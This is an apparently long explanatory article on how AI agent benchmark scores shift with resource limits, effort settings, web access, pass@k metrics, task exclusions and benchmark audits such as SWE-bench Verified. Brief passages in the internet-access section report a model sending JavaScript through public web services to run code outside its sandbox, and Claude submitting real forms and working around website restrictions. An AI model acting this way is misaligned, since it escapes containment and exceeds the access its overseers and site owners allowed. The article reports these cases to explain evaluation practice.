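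The problem came up again in version 3.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that agents were failing some tasks because the budget was too small. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing amounts that did not affect the result. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time in some trials. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

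Terminal-Bench now counts any change to the agent's resources as a new major version, so everyone has to run the test again. Scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not comparable. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reported 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 34.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 4.0 leaderboard, the order is reversed, with Fable 5 at 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. Version 4.0 also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19, so the new resource limits may explain only part of the change in scores.

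There is some evidence that version 4.0 is more stable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares Anthropic's own results for two older models with those on the public leaderboard. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, and Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. Anthropic considers both gaps to be within the noise, but it suspects that the choice of container provider affects a few tasks.

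### The question about Muse Spark

In July 2026, Meta published a Terminal-Bench 2.1 result for its model Muse Spark 1.1. GodelNumbering objected that Meta had raised the resource limits and argued that this disqualified the result.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) confirms that resources were "capped at 6 CPU cores and 8GB RAM". Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the previous model and Terminal-Bench 2.0, gives the same figures for each task's container. By GodelNumbering's count, none of the 89 tasks in version 2.1 allows six cores and only eight allow 8GB. Meta does not discuss the official limits or whether its own changed the score. A commenter claimed that Meta's limits inflated the result, but no primary source confirms this. Osmani, in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, also describes the concern as "a community observation, not an audited finding".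 He asked Meta to publish its resource limits, though they were in the evaluation report.

Another commenter, meric_, replied to GodelNumbering that Anthropic does not enforce the strict limits either, and that its study found no significant gain from up to three times the recommended resources. A summary page on the benchmark, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, supports the first claim, listing a hard limit of 3x for Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview.

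This reply covers only increases of up to 3x. If a task specifies one core and 2GB, as in GodelNumbering's example, Meta's container provides six times the processing power and four times the memory. In Anthropic's experiment, extra resources had begun to help by that point. But for other tasks, Meta's limits were closer to the official ones, and version 2.1 had already enlarged the budgets that were clearly too small. The effect on Meta's score could be nothing or a few points. Meta would have to rerun the test with the official limits to find out.

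### Reasoning effort

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Higher effort uses more tokens, so it takes longer and costs more. Anthropic's settings are low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

Higher reasoning effort often raises scores. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark that the software company Cursor runs, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at max. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 70.5% at max. Fable 5.1 is therefore 2.9 points ahead when both run at max, but would appear 2.5 points behind if its medium score were compared with Fable 5's max score.

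Anthropic compares models at different effort settings in its results for FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software tasks from the company Cognition. On the larger of the benchmark's two versions, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% at medium effort and Fable 5 scored 64.9% at xhigh. On the smaller version, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% and Fable 5 scored 53.5% at the same settings.

Fable 5.1's score peaks at medium effort because FrontierCode's grader fails any change to a file outside the scope of the task, even a correct and helpful one. As effort increases, the model passes more of the checks on whether its code is correct, but it also makes more small changes that nobody asked for, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file or editing a documentation page. Fable 5 made fewer such changes, and its score kept rising with effort.

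Which model is better on FrontierCode therefore depends on the effort setting. Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead at low and medium effort, while Fable 5 is ahead at high, xhigh and max. Anthropic normally reports results at max effort, which would have made Fable 5.1 look worse here. Choosing the setting with the highest score also tends to raise the published score by chance. However, Anthropic states both settings and explains the decline, and the older model is still ahead in its comparison. Anthropic also found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced the unwanted edits, but it left that instruction out of the reported test.

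Another approach is to run every model at its highest setting. Meta did this for Muse Spark 1.1, comparing it with Gemini at high, Claude at max and GPT at xhigh. These names do not stand for equal amounts of reasoning, and the highest setting can change from one release to the next. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares that model at max, which scored 75.4 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, with Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh, which scored 55.0. If xhigh was the older model's highest setting, the comparison shows what customers gain from the new release, but not how much of the gain comes from extra reasoning.

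Score comparisons are more informative when developers also report the cost. On CursorBench, GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 67.2% for $5.69 per task, while Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored slightly higher for $3.53.

### Internet access

Internet access lets an agent install packages and read documentation, as a programmer would, but it can also let the agent look up the answers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions were public. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a compiled program, such as the search tool ripgrep, and must write code that behaves the same way. ProgramBench forbids internet use because the agent could otherwise download the original source code.

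Internet access also makes a test less repeatable. In version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers repaired nine tasks that relied on something online that had changed since the benchmark was built.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, all three Claude models in the Fable 5.1 system card do worse without tools. Fable 5.1 falls from 65.0% to 60.9%, Fable 5 from 63.8% to 57.8%, and Opus 5 from 63.6% to 56.6%. The tools include both web search and code execution, and Anthropic did not test them separately, so some of the difference may not come from web search.

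Developers can also allow limited web access. For this exam, Meta blocks four websites, including Hugging Face, which hosts many AI datasets. Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss the exam, both in searches and when the model opens pages. It then has Claude Opus 5 check every transcript for signs that the model took answers from such sources, and marks confirmed cases as wrong. These measures can only lower the score, but they make it a better measure of what the exam is supposed to test.

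Anthropic also restricts the tool that fetches web pages, so the model can only open an address that has already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results or as a link on an earlier page. Anthropic introduced the rule for security reasons, after its tests showed that a model free to make up addresses could send JavaScript code to public web services. Those services would run the code outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent, and the code could then make any web request. The restriction also changes the test slightly, because a model that remembers the address of a useful page has to find a link to it first.

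In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in internal use. If a test relied on the live web before the change, it now runs under different conditions, so a change in its score may not reflect a change in the model.

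## What does a success rate mean when the agent gets several tries?

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A tester who records several attempts can turn them into a percentage in different ways, and the results may be dozens of points apart for the same agent. The usual measures are:

- Pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.
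- Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.
- Best-of-n, the success rate when the agent makes n attempts, a selection rule picks one, and the grader scores only that one.
- The average over n runs, which is the mean score of n complete passes through the benchmark. It estimates pass@1 with less noise than a single run.

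As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) rises and pass^k (the chance that all of them succeed) falls. A score labelled pass@1 may come from one run or from 25, and Bjarnason and colleagues complain that researchers too rarely report how many runs they used.

### Calculating the rates from recorded attempts

Suppose the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. There are C(n,k) ways to draw k of these attempts. C(n−c,k) of the draws contain only failures, and C(c,k) contain only successes. The estimates for the task are therefore

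pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With 6 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 86.7%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33.3%. It is tempting to put the observed rate of 0.6 straight into the probability formulas, which gives 84% and 36%. But on average this shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because it treats an uncertain rate as exact. The formulas above do not have this bias if the attempts are independent.

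Neither measure follows from pass@1 alone. Take an agent that solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time:

pass@1 = ½ × (0.9 + 0.3) = 60%

pass@5 = ½ × (1 − 0.1⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 92%

pass^5 = ½ × (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 30%.

Other agents with the same pass@1 can have very different values. The last column gives the standard deviation of the success rate from a single run on 500 tasks. It equals √(m/500), where m is the average of p(1 − p) across the tasks and p is the agent's chance of solving a given task.

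| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Solves half the tasks 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 92% | 30% | 1.7 points |
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | 99% | 8% | 2.2 points |

A real agent solves some tasks on nearly every try, some almost never, and others only some of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% for the open model DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five tries (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 below 1%. A stronger model, Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% in another scaffold.

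### How much do identical runs differ?

Bjarnason and colleagues found the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs by testing twelve setups ten times each. The setups combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely next word, so identical runs should give identical results, but they still differed, with standard deviations above 1.5 points in some setups. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change an occasional word, and the agent then continues from a different text. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up following different strategies. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

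A stable overall score can hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one setup of GLM-5.1 five times, and its quality index, which runs from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94. But the agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 of the 32 scenarios, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

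*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises testers to measure the spread in their own setup, because the 2.2-to-6.0-point range is not universal. In its example, one agent led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks in a single run. One task contributed an advantage of 0.300, and without repeated runs nobody could tell whether the lead was stable. Leading models' scores also vary between runs. Five trials of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a version of SWE-bench with screenshots ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, according to a summary page on the benchmark.

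Repeating the runs reduces this noise, but small differences take many runs to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the true gap between two agents is δ, the usual formula for the number of runs per agent is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a 1-point gap. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same numbers from a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues.

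A large gap can be distinguished from chance without such effort. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific work in a terminal, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The software company Vellum reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model, so Fable 5.1 clearly did better. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0%, and its 4.3-point lead over Fable 5 could easily be due to chance.

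### The bias from publishing the best run

Like the best of several equally good variants, the best of several identical runs tends to score above the agent's true success rate. The size of the error follows from the fact that the best of m scores is below some value x only if all m scores are below x. If the scores vary around the same true rate in a bell curve, the best one will on average exceed that rate by

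∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

standard errors, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For five runs the integral is 1.16. With a standard error of 2 points, the best of five is therefore expected to be about 2.3 points too high.

| Number of runs or settings | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess if the standard error is 2 points |
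|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |

Bjarnason and colleagues' data fit this formula well. In ten runs with R2E-Gym, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula predicts a best run 2.2 points above the average, and the actual best run, at 26.4%, was 2.5 points above.

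The same calculation applies when a developer tries five prompts, scaffolds or effort settings that are equally good. If the settings differ in quality, the one with the highest score is probably better than most of the others, but its score will still tend to be too high. The developer can avoid this bias by running the chosen setting again and publishing only the new result.

Picking the best complete run raises a score much less than counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds (pass@k). DeepSWE-preview's best run out of ten in R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, while its pass@5 was 52.9%. Even the best run includes some unlucky failures, which pass@k ignores if another attempt at the same task succeeds.

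### Choosing among attempts without knowing the answer

To calculate pass@k, the tester grades all the attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them passes. This amounts to having an oracle that always recognises a correct solution, which someone using the agent on a new problem usually lacks. A programmer given five different fixes for a bug has to choose one, and may choose badly. Best-of-n grades only the chosen attempt, so it can never exceed pass@n on the same attempts.

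Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, measured how much the decision costs. Their system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce ten candidate repairs for every issue in SWE-bench Verified, each with a test script that the model wrote itself. For 69.8% of the issues, at least one candidate was correct. They then compared several ways of choosing a candidate without looking at the benchmark's hidden tests:

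| How the system chose | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| A model chose among all ten | 52.0% |
| The candidate that passed the most model-written tests | 53.0% |
| Tests narrowed the field to three, then a model chose | 55.6% |
| The same, but the model could write and run further tests | 57.4% |
| Oracle | 69.8% |

The success rate of a random choice estimates how often a single attempt within this system would succeed. Where a correct candidate existed, the best selector picked one 82% of the time, compared with 66% for a random choice, which closed about half of the gap between random choice and the oracle. The whole experiment cost about $2,300, and choosing among the candidates accounted for less than 6% of that.

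Ehrlich and colleagues also applied their selector to a pool that included repairs from the four leading systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The pool contained a correct repair for 80.8% of the issues, and the selector chose a correct one for 66.2%. That was better than the best single system in the pool, which scored 62.8%, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, where the researchers work, says the selector recovered less than half of the possible gain. Producing more candidates makes it more likely that one is correct, but it can also make the correct one harder to pick.

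CodeMonkeys submits only one repair per issue, so its 57.4% is a pass@1 score for the complete system. A system can make any number of attempts before submitting and still report its score as pass@1. Readers comparing two pass@1 scores therefore also need to know whether either system ran attempts in parallel.

### The two scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic published two coding scores for several of its models, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. One score came from ordinary attempts, and a higher one came from parallel test-time compute, which means running several attempts at once and choosing among them. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* charted the SWE-bench Verified results and referred readers to an appendix for the scaffold. According to the launch notes, as quoted in the Chinese-language blog post *细看 Claude 3.7 两个重要的 Benchmark*, the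 model scored 62.3% on all 500 tasks with single attempts, and 70.3% with "internal scoring and custom scaffold on a reduced subset of problems".

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* explains how Anthropic produced the higher score. The model wrote many solutions, the system threw out those that failed the tests visible in the repository, and a scoring model chose among the rest.

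The parallel attempts do not account for all of the 8-point difference between the two scores. The reduced subset had 489 tasks, a number also given by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests. Paper Notes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports a score of 63.7% on that subset without parallel attempts. The custom scaffold and the choice among attempts therefore added 6.6 points, and the smaller set of tasks added 1.4. Both single-attempt scores correspond to about 311 solved tasks, so all of the 1.4 points seems to come from dividing by 489 instead of 500.

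Customers could not use the method behind the higher score, parallel test-time compute. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published the same day, says that the company's researchers were experimenting with the method and that it was not available in the released model. The post also reports a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which took the equivalent of 256 samples per question and a scoring model. On an exam like this, a simpler way to choose an answer is to take the most common one. A majority vote is harder to apply to software repairs, because two correct repairs can use different code.

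Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed in May. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives the single-attempt scores in its main text and explains the higher ones in an appendix:

| Model | Single attempts | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |

This time both scores covered all 500 tasks. The appendix describes the same selection method and says it used no information from the hidden tests, so the higher scores are best-of-n, not pass@n. But it gives the number of attempts only as "multiple", so readers cannot tell how many attempts the extra 7 points took or repeat the evaluation.

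Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* said at the time that scores with parallel compute were not a standard way to present a new model. But xAI published them too. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares that model's 84.8% on GPQA with 84.6% for xAI's Grok 3 beta, which came from a majority vote over 64 tries. It also lists OpenAI's o3-mini at 79.7%, with high reasoning effort and no mention of a vote.

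### Averages and separate modes in 2026

Anthropic now usually publishes an average. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores in the system card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials unless the card states otherwise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Averaging also avoids the bias from choosing the best run, if the developer includes every run it made.

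Averaging over several trials does not correct for a difference in setup. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), an automatically compiled timeline, reports a gain of 0.52 points on SWE-bench Verified from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 score was an average of 25 trials run with a modified prompt. More trials would make the score more precise but would not show whether the model or the prompt caused the gain.

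Developers now tend to report scores from several agents working together separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a separate section for multi-agent results, including those on a multi-agent version of ProgramBench. Google similarly evaluates Gemini 3 Deep Think as a separate product.

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Deep Think shows that the number of tries can vary within one document. The default is pass@1. For the small sets of international olympiad problems, Google averaged four runs in mathematics and eight in physics and chemistry. It used a single attempt for Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. It reports pass@8 for every model on a condensed-matter physics benchmark, so the comparison between models is fair, but a single attempt shouldn't be expected to do as well.

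### How consistent are the best models?

An average over five runs doesn't show whether the agent will solve the same task every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this outcome consistency, and notes that users lose trust in an agent that approves a request on one attempt and denies it on the next. It also measures whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to anyone auditing them, and whether the cost stays similar. The maintainers of HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, have stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

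Some of the most recent data on consistency come from chat models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so this is not an agent benchmark. The questions form 136 families, each with four variants of the same problem. Every model answered each question six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

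| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure.

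Even so, the models were far more consistent than their single-try scores might suggest. If every answer were an independent draw, a model with a 97.8% chance of getting each one right would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, and one with a 91.2% chance only 23%. The actual figures are higher because the wrong answers cluster on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

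Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly in an earlier trial, so these rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Individual human testers, working without calculators or other aids, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Decisions about what counts as a failure also have a larger effect on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of attempts, but counting those refusals as wrong lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

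### When are several tries a fair test?

The main argument for reporting best-of-n is that users can also pay for several attempts. A programmer can ask for ten repairs, run the project's tests on each and keep the best, which would cost less than $5 per issue at CodeMonkeys' prices. For such a user, the single-try score understates what the model can do. This argument holds if the developer states the number of attempts, the cost and the selection method, and if users can get a selector that is about as good. It is unclear whether users could get one comparable to the internal scoring model Anthropic used for Claude 4.

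Many tasks have no reliable selector. A repository's tests can rule out some bad repairs, but no similar check exists for a market analysis or a summary of a long contract. The user would have to read all ten versions, and might still prefer one that is well written but wrong. The gain from extra attempts then depends on the user's judgement, which a benchmark score obtained with the developer's selector does not measure.

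Several tries also don't help when the agent's actions take effect immediately. An agent can write ten candidate repairs in separate copies of a repository, and someone can then pick one. But if it sends an email, pays an invoice or deletes a customer's records, a better attempt later doesn't undo the first. If it files the same expense claim three times, the company may pay it three times. For these tasks, pass@1 and pass^k are better guides than pass@k. Pass@k is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, since a single success may be enough.

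## What happens to a score when tasks are left out or corrected?

A developer can run 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and still publish the result under the benchmark's name. Readers who know how many tasks were left out can calculate how far the score could be from the full-set score. For the best-known coding results of 2025, the difference is a few points at most and probably less than one. The score can change much more when developers leave out more tasks, correct tasks or fail to grade some attempts.

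### The range of possible scores

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, the developer leaves out m of them, and the agent solves a share r of the rest. The agent has then solved r(N − m) tasks. If it would have failed every missing task, its rate on the full set is that number divided by N. If it would have solved them all, the rate is m/N higher. The full-set rate R therefore lies in the range

r(N − m)/N ≤ R ≤ (r(N − m) + m)/N.

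The range is m/N wide whatever the score, so leaving out 23 of 500 tasks gives a range of 4.6 points. A high reported score could overstate the score on all N tasks by more than it could understate it. With 23 tasks missing, a reported 90% could be up to 4.1 points too high but only 0.5 points too low.

The position of the true value within the range depends on q, the share of the missing tasks that the agent would have solved:

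R − r = (m/N)(q − r).

Leaving tasks out doesn't change an agent's score if the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, but it raises the score if the missing tasks are harder. These formulas treat the result on each task as fixed, so they don't include the additional variation between identical runs.

### GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its main models of 2025. In its GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI explains that the solutions to these tasks could not run on its infrastructure. It also reports that GPT-4.1's score drops from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures. News coverage, such as ITPro's *OpenAI wants developers using its new GPT-4.1 models*, reported the higher score.

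OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fixed subset of 477 tasks validated on the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* adds that the solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on those systems. Anthropic reported two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used 489 tasks for the higher one, which involved parallel attempts.

The table applies the formula to these scores and to those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic ran the two Claude 4 models on all 500 tasks, so their scores don't need a range.

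| Model | Tasks | Reported score | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% to 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single attempts | 489 | 63.7% | 62.3% to 64.5% |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% to 70.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel attempts | 489 | 70.3% | 68.8% to 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, single attempts | 500 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single attempts | 500 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
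| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% to 76.1% |

Most of the rankings would hold regardless of the results on the missing tasks. GPT-4.1 stays behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 stays behind both Claude 4 models, and GPT-5 stays ahead of o3. The score ranges for o3 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with parallel attempts overlap, but o3's score is based on single attempts, while Claude's is based on a choice among several.

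Counting the 23 missing tasks could in principle erase GPT-5's lead over the Claude 4 models. To stay ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 7 of them, or about 30%. It solved 75% of the tasks it attempted, so it would lose that lead only if the missing tasks were unusually hard for it.

### Were the missing tasks unusually hard?

Epoch AI left 16 tasks out of its version of SWE-bench because they did not run reliably, and its SWE-bench page lists the reasons. Some tests need network access, for instance, and some repositories clash with the software versions that the task specifies. Epoch checked how leaving these tasks out would change a published result. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the SWE-bench maintainers' leaderboard and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks.

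Those two percentages imply that GPT-5 Mini solved about 10 of the 16 omitted tasks, or 63%, close to its rate on the rest. Leaving them out would add at most 3.2 points to a model's score, if the model solved none of them and every other task. Epoch considers that case unlikely because agents on the maintainers' leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once.

The check covers one model, and the 16 tasks Epoch left out may not be among the 23 OpenAI left out. But both left tasks out for similar reasons, which had more to do with the testers' computers than with how hard the bugs were. If GPT-5 had solved 63% of the 23 missing tasks, it would have scored about 74.3% on the full set, still ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

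Developers can also repair the test environment. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic did so after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used all 500 tasks for later releases.

### Larger exclusions and corrected answers

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a ProgramBench result that leaves out 34 of the benchmark's 200 tasks. Depending on how many of those 34 an agent would solve, its score on the full set could fall within a 17-point range. For example, an agent that solved 60% of the remaining 166 tasks could score anywhere from 49.8% to 66.8% on all 200.

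In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used an agent to write the tests for the rebuilt programs by probing the originals. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, these programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. One unfair test can make a whole task impossible, so it is reasonable to leave some tasks out.

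The standard rules set a six-hour limit, which Anthropic lifted, and allow 1,000 steps per task. Lifting the time limit can only help an agent that would otherwise run out of time, whereas excluding tasks can move the score in either direction. Scores from models that all ran on the same 166 tasks without a time limit can still be compared fairly with each other, but not with scores obtained under the standard rules. Readers could also confuse the benchmark with Vetto's version, a set of 50 tasks that the company built on the same idea to make the test fairer and more reliable.

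The Fable 5.1 card also includes a physics result with 31 corrected problems. A correction keeps the task but changes its wording or the answer the grader accepts. If a tester corrects m of N tasks, the score can rise or fall by at most m/N. Fixing a faulty answer key raises the score of a model that had answered correctly and lowers the score of one that had given the faulty answer. Scores from before the correction can't be compared with later ones unless someone regrades the old answers.

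By contrast, Anthropic's rule of marking looked-up answers on Humanity's Last Exam as wrong can only lower a score.

### How SWE-bench Verified replaced SWE-bench

Sometimes the cleaned set of tasks replaces the original. GPT-4o scored 16% on SWE-bench with the best open-source scaffold. The same model scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks kept after OpenAI's screening in 2024.

OpenAI reports that it removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks the developers checked. They had flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, including many for both.

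If all the removed tasks had been impossible, GPT-4o's score would have risen to about 50%, because its 16% would have come entirely from the 31.7% of tasks that remained. The actual score of 33.2% implies that it solved roughly 8% of the removed tasks:

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%.

This is an approximation, since the 500 tasks are not a random sample of those that passed the screening. But it fits OpenAI's view that the screening probably removed too many tasks. Most of the removed tasks were much harder for GPT-4o than the others, and some were solvable.

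A higher score could also mean that the new set contains more easy tasks. The share of tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour fell from about 22% to less than 10%. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each difficulty level, averaged over several scaffolds. Scores also rose within difficulty levels, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. By contrast, scores on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset, were higher than on the full set mainly because its creators had chosen easier tasks.

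OpenAI published its annotations for all the tasks it had screened, so anyone could check the decisions or make a different selection. With the backing of the benchmark's creators, it presented the new set as the successor to both SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite. Developers soon began using the new set in their model announcements.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

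OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the agent could not know. For example, one test for the Python tool Pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if it gives the function another name. In 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other 7 tasks had various problems.

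The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also be faulty.

If the 82 tasks were all impossible, no honest score could exceed 83.6%. Morph, which sells access to coding models, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, taken from a site that collects developers' own results. On the full set, that score would require solving at least 57 of the 82 tasks. Some of the tasks may be easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or the model may have learned requirements that the task descriptions left out.

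OpenAI found an example of the second explanation in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Removing the faulty tasks would not have solved this problem, because a model may also remember the solutions to tasks with fair tests. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI.

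### SWE-Bench Pro and its second version

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, with reference solutions that change 107 lines of code on average. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people rewrote the problem descriptions and added lists of requirements to tell agents what the tests check for. To discourage developers from training on the code, Scale took the 731 public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. Scale keeps another 1,134 tasks private.

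OpenAI also audited this benchmark, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, followed by two separate reviews. In one, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

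Some of these faults had raised scores. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let an incomplete repair pass, as the main problem. The agents made the same choice in only 4.1% of tasks. Correcting a low-coverage test can only lower a score, and correcting an overly strict one can only raise it, so the 30% estimate doesn't show whether the published scores were too high or too low.

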